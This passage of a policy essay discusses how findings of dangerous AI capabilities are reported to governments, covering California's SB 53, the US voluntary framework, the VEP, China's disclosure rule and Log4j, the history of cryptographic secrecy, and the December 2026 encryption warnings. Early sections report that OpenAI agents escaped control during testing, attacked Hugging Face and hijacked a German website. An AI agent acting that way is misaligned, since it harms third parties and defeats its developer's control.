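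California had to use other laws to find out more. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued in November under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are right, most of the incidents were too minor for SB 53 or fell outside its categories, and the state couldn't get the full story quickly even with a subpoena.

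### The voluntary system in Washington

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents or capabilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a first step toward a rule on capabilities. It told developers of very large models to report their training, who held the weights, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on genetic sequences, but it didn't specify exactly what the reports should contain. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024, with quarterly reports, but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

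In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice.

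Companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the details, and The Information found in November that the administration was still refusing to release them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which findings, if any, a company is supposed to report to the government.

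Access to a model also doesn't replace a report about it. Officials with 30 days to examine a model may miss an ability that its developer spent months learning to draw out. And a framework built around releases may never cover a finding from a model the company plans to keep private, such as the one behind Anthropic's lattice attack.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main technical contact for the companies. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with it for testing before release. CAISI can run tests and compare models from different companies, but it works through agreements like these and is not a regulator.

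On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company promised to do four things:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
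3. have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

The reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four promises requires the company to tell the government about a dangerous finding. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated these deadlines, so some of the people closest to the process may want to use a dangerous capability as well as guard against it.

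### Academics and outside evaluators

The two state laws apply to people who train frontier models, which universities can rarely afford to do. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. An outside evaluator such as METR has no duty to report under either law, however alarming its results. In Europe, the duty likewise falls on the model's provider.

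Both groups may report voluntarily. California has an online portal where members of the public can submit incidents confidentially (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and New York must set up something similar. California officials are required to review only the reports that come from developers. The portal is also a poor fit for capability findings. By law, it must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and an academic who discovers that a free model can design a toxin would have no good answer.

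An evaluator's contract may forbid such a report. Before testing an unreleased model, evaluators could ask for a clause that lets them tell a named public agency about a severe danger. They then wouldn't have to choose between staying silent and breaking the contract. The clause would do little harm to an honest developer, since the agency could keep the information confidential.

### What happens after a report arrives

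California asks when the incident happened, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, along with a short, plain description. After reviewing the report, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sending it, they must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

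SB 53 sets no deadline for any of this and does not mention warning the companies or people in danger. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, but another victim might not notice an attack. If a developer knew of one and told only the state, the victim's safety would depend on an official deciding to pass the warning on.

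The public learns little from these reports. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined figures each year. Legislators also lack information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Officials also have to decide which reports to read first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 are truly dangerous. A first check catches nine of those 10 but also flags 5% of the rest, or about 50 reports. Specialists then have 59 reports to study, only nine of them dangerous, and one dangerous report has been discarded. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more useful warnings but would also require more staff. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie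 Endowment report, lists triage among the choices California still has to make and recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller design, in which developers would report dangerous capabilities and near misses as well as actual harm. Its examples include evidence that a model can find software flaws or compromise cryptographic systems, so the design would have covered Anthropic's lattice attack.

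Under this design, a government body that receives a report consults specialists in fields such as public health or national security. It then asks the developer for more information, runs or requests further tests, and recommends changes to regulations if necessary. Meanwhile, other developers check whether their own models pose the same danger and improve their safeguards.

The central idea is *differential disclosure*, in which each recipient gets only the information it needs. The government could see how a company trained a model, but competitors would see only the risks and the ways of reducing them. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. The company might also tell only some government agencies about a dangerous ability. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and admit that governments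 will need time to develop all of these.

They also acknowledge that reporting can backfire, because a company that must hand over its test results may run fewer rigorous tests. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours for companies that report, along with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. In the California lawsuit, the state is using OpenAI's own admissions against it, which shows why company lawyers would want such protection. But a safe harbour that covered the underlying conduct would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting it. A better one would stop the state from using the report as evidence but still let it prove negligence from other records.

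The design is least developed for defenders, such as software maintainers and DNA synthesis companies. It covers what governments, developers and experts should do with a report, but defenders may need the warning most. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would fill that gap.

### When the state wants to keep a flaw

Governments also use software flaws to spy, investigate crimes and attack enemies' systems. The United States decides whether to reveal a flaw or keep it through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP). The White House published its current charter in November 2017, after critics had accused the NSA of keeping too many flaws secret. It works roughly like this:

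1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat normally tells the other agencies within one working day, and they have five working days to respond.
3. If they disagree, they have seven working days to seek a compromise. After that, a board with members from defence, intelligence, law enforcement, commerce and other departments tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't.
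4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven working days if possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The board weighs how many people use the product, how badly attackers could hurt them, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. The charter exempts from this review flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. A researcher who reports a flaw to an agency with a publication date therefore has some protection, although an agency could still try to use the flaw before users install the patch. The charter also has a less reassuring exemption for flaws that agencies obtain under confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign partners.

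The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including 10 they had held since earlier years. The number they kept is secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

The yearly review was reasonable if other people rarely find the same flaw. At the rediscovery rate implied by RAND's collection, the chance that somebody else learns of a flaw within a year is about 6%. If attackers with capable AI models find any given flaw at an average rate of twice a year, the chance is 86%. The board would then need to repeat its review every month or two, and to judge far more flaws than it has in the past.

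The charter also covers only flaws in particular products, not a model's general ability to find them. An agency that learns of such an ability through early access could use it to search foreign software for flaws, and there is no published process like the VEP for deciding whether defenders should benefit first.

### China's rule and the Log4j flaw

China requires earlier reporting to the state. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Researchers need special permission to publish a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

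Two days is too short for most vendors to write a patch, so the ministry collects descriptions of flaws that attackers could still exploit. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how the ministry shares this information with other bodies, including some tied to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial because Microsoft couldn't observe what happened to individual reports.

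A case soon showed what the government expected. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain it. Log4j is a free component that records events in a huge number of Java programs. The flaw let an attacker take over a server just by getting it to record a particular line of text. The volunteers began working on a fix, but the flaw became public on 9 December, and attackers around the world were soon using it.

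Chen had done what coordinated vulnerability disclosure asks of a finder. But the ministry said it had heard about the flaw only on 9 December, and from another organisation. Later that month it suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The two-day duty falls on a product's maker, and Alibaba hadn't made Log4j. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude from the suspension that they should tell the ministry early even when the rule doesn't clearly require it.

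If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of telling Apache, the Chinese state would have known about the flaw 13 days before the public did. It could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or break into foreign ones. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the case, found no evidence that China had exploited the flaw before it became public. The panel was still troubled by the reporting rule, because it could give the state a chance to exploit future flaws before the public learns of them.

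The rule has also reduced the information Chinese security companies get to build protections for their customers. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. It had been investigating whether a leak from its early-warning programme had helped hackers exploit its SharePoint software.

The EU has adopted a milder duty. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are already using. Security experts had warned that this too would create a store of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or steal. The danger is smaller than in China because at least one attacker already knows about every flaw the duty covers.

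### Which government to tell

A finding often concerns several countries. An American company may train the model, a British institute may test it, and the vulnerable software may run worldwide. The company will usually tell its own government first, since that government can punish it, but other governments may have just as much to protect.

Existing laws do little to pass warnings to other countries. SB 53 lets California send reports to other American authorities but doesn't mention foreign ones. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. If California had received a report of that incident, the German government would have had to learn of it from the company, Washington or the website's owner. The EU's rules at least give the AI Office a direct channel to American companies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over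 lab incidents* (2026) called the 2026 incidents the first test of how well that channel works.

Allied governments share some intelligence, and their AI safety institutes cooperate on testing, but no public agreement requires them to warn each other about a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave the US government its lattice papers two weeks before publication. Germany's cybersecurity agency was still examining the RSA rumour on the day the papers came out, which suggests that nobody had fully briefed it. If an attack were practical, countries that were warned late might not protect their hospitals and banks in time.

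Poorer countries and political rivals usually hear about a danger last. Warning every government would make a leak almost certain and inform some of the most likely attackers. But a finder can share protective instructions, such as which product to update or which orders to screen, more widely than the details of the danger. The US government can also choose to pass a warning to countries that a company has no secure way to contact.

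### When no law requires a report

The most practical reason to tell a government is that it can organise a defence. The US cybersecurity agency CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install a patch and can warn many private companies at once. When no patch is possible, public authorities may be the only ones who can buy vaccines, restrict a material or pay for new infrastructure.

A government may also know whether an attacker already has the finding, which a company can only guess. An intelligence agency, for example, may have intercepted the attacker's plans. In the model of delay, the best time to publish depends on the chance that an attacker already has the finding, so the finder should stop waiting if the agency says that a hostile state is already using the flaw.

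Legitimacy is another reason to tell the government. If a private company leaves millions of people exposed for three months while a patch is prepared, it is deciding for people who never agreed to let it do so. A democratic government answers to voters and courts. This argument is much weaker when the government acts under secret rules, as the United States does with its framework for early access.

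The strongest objection to telling the government is that it may use the finding instead of defending against it. Its secrets can also leak. The NSA exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue. It then warned Microsoft, apparently because it had learned that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. An earlier warning would have given people years to install the patch instead of two months.

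A company may also fear the government's reaction. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, justified or not, gives other companies a reason to describe their findings cautiously or withhold them. Clear public criteria for ordering withdrawals would reduce that fear and still let the government order them.

These objections are strongest for flaws that a maintainer can fix quickly. Telling a government first would do little to help the repair and would give spies a usable weapon until the flaw was fixed, so the finder should tell the maintainer before the government, as Chen did, or at the same time. If many organisations must then install the patch, a defensive agency such as CISA is a safer contact than an intelligence service, and a firm publication date leaves less time for misuse. But if a model can help design a pathogen, no vendor can patch the danger and health authorities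 need as much time as possible to prepare, so the developer should tell the government promptly, even if the law doesn't require it.

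## When a state wants a finding kept secret: cryptography from 1970 to December 2026

A government that learns of a dangerous finding may decide to keep it secret. Cryptography has the longest record of such decisions, because the agencies that protect a country's messages also try to read everyone else's. A weakness in a common form of encryption gives an agency such as the NSA a way into foreign systems, but it also leaves systems in the agency's own country vulnerable.

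### Secrets that outsiders found again

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret paper that this was unnecessary. The receiver could publish a way of locking messages and keep the means of unlocking them private. Ellis showed that this was possible in principle but couldn't say how to do it in practice.

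Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption in November 1973, reportedly after about half an hour's thought. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from the product. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA but made little use of it, partly because computers were too slow.

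Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, and a key exchange like Williamson's, in November 1976. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT came up with nearly the same system as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ didn't reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Another well-documented secret was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers by studying how a small difference between two messages changes their encrypted versions. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. The designers knew about the method by 1974 and strengthened DES against it, but didn't explain their design. Don Coppersmith of IBM wrote in 1994 that the company had kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because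 the method worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage by publishing it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| The RSA system | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3.5 years |
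| Key exchange over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The average gap is about seven years, but four cases are too few to tell how long secrets usually last. The table leaves out any discovery that an agency still keeps to itself, so the true average may be longer. On the other hand, outsiders can have an idea well before they publish it. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a form of public-key encryption in 1974, but a journal rejected his paper and it didn't appear until 1978. So Ellis's idea was exclusive for less than five years. Nobody has shown when Soviet cryptographers knew any of this.

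Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret hurt people who designed other ciphers. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against this attack. The secrecy also added to a long-running suspicion that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. The agency had supported a short key, which made DES weaker, but the unexplained parts of the design made it stronger.

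DES users lost little from IBM's silence about the attack, because IBM had built in a defence before they bought their systems. But if a weakness turns up in a system that people already use, somebody has to tell them enough to convince them to replace it.

### The NSA against the universities

Once academics began publishing on cryptography, the NSA could no longer keep the subject secret by controlling its own staff. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of the IEEE, an engineers' association, warned that a planned conference might break US arms-export rules, which covered encryption. He suggested that authors might need a licence to present their work to foreigners.

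The warning changed what researchers did even though the government hadn't charged anyone. Rivest and colleagues had promised a copy of their RSA paper to anyone who sent an envelope, and thousands did. MIT held back the copies for months while its lawyers considered the rules. At the conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work in their place because Stanford was more confident of defending a professor in court. A Senate committee later found no evidence that the NSA had directed Meyer to send the warning.

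George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978, the Patent Office responded with a secrecy order under a 1951 law. He could have faced two years in prison for discussing the invention. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, argued publicly that the government should have some power over a small core of cryptographic work, much as it already had over nuclear weapons design. He warned that published research could teach other countries to encrypt their messages so well that the United States could no longer read them, and that it could also expose weaknesses in the systems that protected American secrets.

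In May 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to license what researchers could publish. Funding gave the NSA another way to influence research. In 1980 Adleman learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of a project he had proposed to the civilian National Science Foundation. He objected, fearing that the NSA would then classify the results.

The NSA and several academic societies tried to settle the matter through a study group organised by the American Council on Education. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system of *prepublication review*, in which an outside body reads a manuscript and may ask for delay, cuts or suppression. It was to work roughly like this:

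1. An author sends a cryptography manuscript to the NSA at about the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA reads it promptly and may ask the author to change, postpone or withdraw it, giving reasons as far as secrecy allows.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to a panel of five. The NSA's director chooses two members, and the president's science adviser chooses the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
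4. The panel gives its advice, and the author is free to publish anyway.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that banks, computer networks and ordinary people needed strong encryption, and that a review system would drive good researchers out of the field. He also argued that no one could draw a boundary around cryptography, since it drew on much of mathematics and computer science, and that the NSA could do its job by staying ahead of others, as it always had.

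The review did less damage than Davida feared and probably less good than Inman hoped. Many researchers never sent the NSA anything. The agency asked for changes to only a few of the papers it received, and the system mattered less as the field grew. The author's right to refuse may have kept the review mild, because a reviewer who can only make requests has to save them for cases where the reasons are persuasive.

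Officials pressed harder in two later cases but failed to keep the work secret. In January 1987 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an identification method invented by three Israeli researchers, who had already lectured about it abroad. The order came from the US Army, and the government withdrew it soon after cryptographers complained. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's urging, not to publish a paper by Merkle on fast encryption software. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and it reached thousands of computers.

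In January 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, suggested that scientists in other fields, such as lasers and crop forecasting, might also submit papers for review. A National Academy of Sciences panel advised against a broad review system, and in 1985 President Reagan adopted a policy that fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classified it. The policy distinguishes fundamental research from companies' proprietary work, so it gives little protection to a laboratory that doesn't intend to publish.

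### How the export controls ended

In the 1990s the argument moved from papers to software. United States export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could usually sell products abroad only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 university computers to find such a key in three and a half hours.

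The controls failed for several reasons. Phil Zimmermann had released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Foreign companies could sell the strong encryption that American ones couldn't, and businesses needed it to take payments online.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued the government for requiring a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because the licensing scheme restrained speech in advance. The court agreed to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could now sell most strong encryption abroad after a technical review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government.

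Some of the damage from the export rules outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still supported export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could make browsers use it.

These controls restricted the tools people use to protect themselves. In 2026 the NSA reportedly began to consider a limit on searching for weaknesses, which would still leave everyone free to install better encryption. The history is therefore a poor guide to how much such a limit would harm ordinary users, but a better guide to whether it could be enforced. American rules can't stop foreigners from studying the weaknesses of encryption, just as they couldn't stop them from producing strong encryption.

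### The warnings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported them privately to the US government. The public first heard of this on 2 December, when the NSA told owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

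The official statements that day were hard to interpret. The NSA's release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and, together with quantum computing, pose "a significant threat". In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to those systems.

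The two phrases don't contradict each other, because a danger can be serious without being close. But readers couldn't tell how close it was. "Immediate and widespread" could also allow for an immediate threat to a few targets, such as people whose messages a rich government badly wants to read. That day, eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

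The agencies also did not say whether they meant the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) noticed in *Feds* two clues that the NSA meant something else. The release referred to "companies" in the plural, and the accompanying guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

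Late on 3 December, NIST published a short statement expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the old ones. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the statement named no algorithms and appeared to discuss only Anthropic's published research. Britain's cybersecurity officials confirmed the same day that encryption in use had an undisclosed problem, but said it posed no immediate threat.

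Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Others tried to infer which algorithms were affected from the list in the NSA's guidance. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that some people online feared the banking system would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

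Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, according to Constantin (2026, *Prince*). Cybersecurity shares soared. On Saturday 5 December, the government and the companies tried to calm people. "Bank accounts are not being drained," an unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*).

The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The companies also said they were making it harder for people to use their models to develop new attacks on common encryption.

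The sentences about the lattice papers and the post-quantum standards could both have appeared on 2 December without helping any attacker. Many organisations were being urged to adopt those standards just as they were reading alarming news about them, and the three-day delay prolonged the confusion.

### What unnamed sources say about the pauses

The companies' statement doesn't mention stopping any research. The claim that they did comes from anonymously sourced news reports. The most detailed is a Reuters story of 6 December, which appeared in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October.

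An Axios column from the same day, reposted by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the talks back to the summer. By its account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. Axios couldn't establish whether all three had agreed, whereas Reuters' sources said they had.

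Reuters' sources also said that the NSA was weighing new rules and had shown them to the companies. They described three proposals:

- people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- companies would have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to its questions. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which confirms that the companies are already restricting what customers can do.

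Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the government's role on the record. In a podcast released on 6 December, he said that officials would probably set "the plan and the rules of engagement" for cryptography (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). This supports the reports of a plan, but Altman didn't mention clearances or describe a pause in the remarks that Kitson quotes.

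If the reports are right, the NSA has more influence over AI companies than it had over academics in 1977. Hundreds of professors could publish without its help, and the Constitution limited what it could do to them. Only a few American companies have the most capable models, and the government has already used export controls to take two of those models off the market. A company in that position may treat a request as an order, so the right to refuse, which kept the 1981 system mild for authors, protects it much less.

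### What a bare warning lets defenders do

A warning that leaves out the weakness is more useful in this case than it would be for most software flaws, because organisations can know what to switch to without knowing which old algorithm has a problem. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and the companies say these use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

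Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists the main steps in the NSA's guidance: making an inventory of public-key algorithms, modernising the systems that issue and manage keys, finding equipment that can't be updated, and moving web services to the current version of TLS, the protocol that secures most internet connections. Buyers of new equipment can insist on quantum-resistant encryption, which matters because some devices keep the same encryption for their whole working lives. As a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, the guidance suggested longer keys for some established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit keys for RSA.

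Large companies responded quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Google announced on 3 December that from mid-March it would stop recognising certificates that use P-256, a common elliptic curve, citing "increased urgency".

The warning also gave defenders a reason to hurry even if nobody had a working attack yet. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption does not protect messages that someone has already recorded, so a hospital whose records must stay private for thirty years risks exposing more of them with every month it waits. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, don't carry this risk, because a forger needs a working attack while people still trust the old signatures.

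Without details, however, defenders can't tell what to replace first. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 systems, 200 of which use an affected algorithm, and can replace 20 a month. If it knows which ones are affected, it can replace them all in 10 months, with an average wait of five. If it has to work in random order, replacing all 1,000 takes 50 months, and the average wait for an affected system is 25. Organisations can do better than random by starting with the systems that protect their most sensitive data, but they may still spend the first year replacing encryption that the finding didn't affect.

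They also can't judge how much disruption to accept. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the one before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Programmers then had to fix software that stored only two digits of the year. A rushed change can break important systems. A hospital might reasonably risk an outage if attackers could read its traffic next month, but not if they will need ten years to do it.

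President Trump's order of June 2026 set deadlines for federal agencies that show how long the work could take, though reports differ on what the deadlines cover. According to Otto, the order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but must protect encryption keys in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031.

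Naming the affected algorithms would help defenders set priorities, but it would also show attackers where to look, and the reaction to Google's withheld quantum circuits suggests that some would look hard. By 3 December much of that harm had already happened, because the guidance listed algorithms to remove, an executive who had received a briefing named two families, and outsiders were publishing deductions. An attacker had roughly the same clues as a hospital's security team and probably more time to study them.

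### The case for letting the government decide

The government has a better argument for secrecy here than for an ordinary software flaw, because replacing public-key encryption in banks, satellites, payment terminals and medical devices takes several years. Publishing an attack at the start of that period would expose every system that hadn't yet been updated.

Officials know more about possible attackers. They can also protect the most important networks before a public announcement sets off a race, and check that the replacements work. Altman listed decisions of this kind: the order of events, the verification of algorithms and "who sees what, when". It would be strange for two private companies to settle such questions for the whole internet.

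One reason to pause the search for new attacks is that spies could steal the files describing them. Companies largely set their own security standards, and if their defences are poor, searching for more weaknesses before anyone has repaired the known ones makes a theft more damaging. Security clearances could reduce the risk that an employee passes the files to another country.

Altman's own forecast makes a long period of secrecy harder to defend. On the same podcast, he said he expected many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current encryption. If he is right, the government can start repairs in an orderly way, but it can't keep the findings exclusive until the repairs are complete.

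The choice of agency matters too, because the NSA has the expertise, but seeing each result first would give its code-breakers the first chance to use it. Soghoian doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust an encryption system because it has survived determined attacks. If researchers stop attacking it, people can mistake a lack of reported flaws for security. Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially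 when defenders need time to respond, but doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories.

This position fits the situation in 2026, when organisations all over the world are moving to new standards that have had far less testing than RSA. The same kinds of research that find attacks on the old systems can also test the new ones, and a flaw would cost much less to fix if it were found before everyone had installed the new standard. A pause on all AI-powered cryptography would also stop that testing.

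Goldwasser's approach works only if the companies can keep unpublished attacks secure, so the NSA's reported fear of theft is a more serious objection than any general worry about research. A narrower pause could address this by stopping work on attacks against systems still in use while tests of their replacements continue. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a business interest, but her argument about testing does not depend on it.

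### Soghoian's case against a state monopoly

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objects to the government controlling the information and limiting research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, predicting that foreign companies would do the work that Americans couldn't.

Soghoian also thinks the secrecy has silenced the people best able to explain the danger. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know about the findings have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. The public then had to rely mainly on the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, partly because it has tried to weaken encryption standards, so they may discount its advice even when it is sound.

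Soghoian's most serious charge is that if the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept them secret in order to spy, an earlier warning could have given everyone time for a planned upgrade. We can't tell from the public evidence whether it had. It wouldn't be unprecedented, since GCHQ and the NSA were years ahead of outsiders in the 1970s. But the NSA also kept a secret that IBM used to strengthen DES, a public standard. Either way, Soghoian is right that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in a decision that could leave the whole economy exposed.

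Opposing a monopoly on a finding doesn't settle when to publish it. Foreign researchers may find the same weaknesses next year, but releasing the attack now would give it to every criminal group while almost everyone was still using the old encryption.

### How long a secret like this could last

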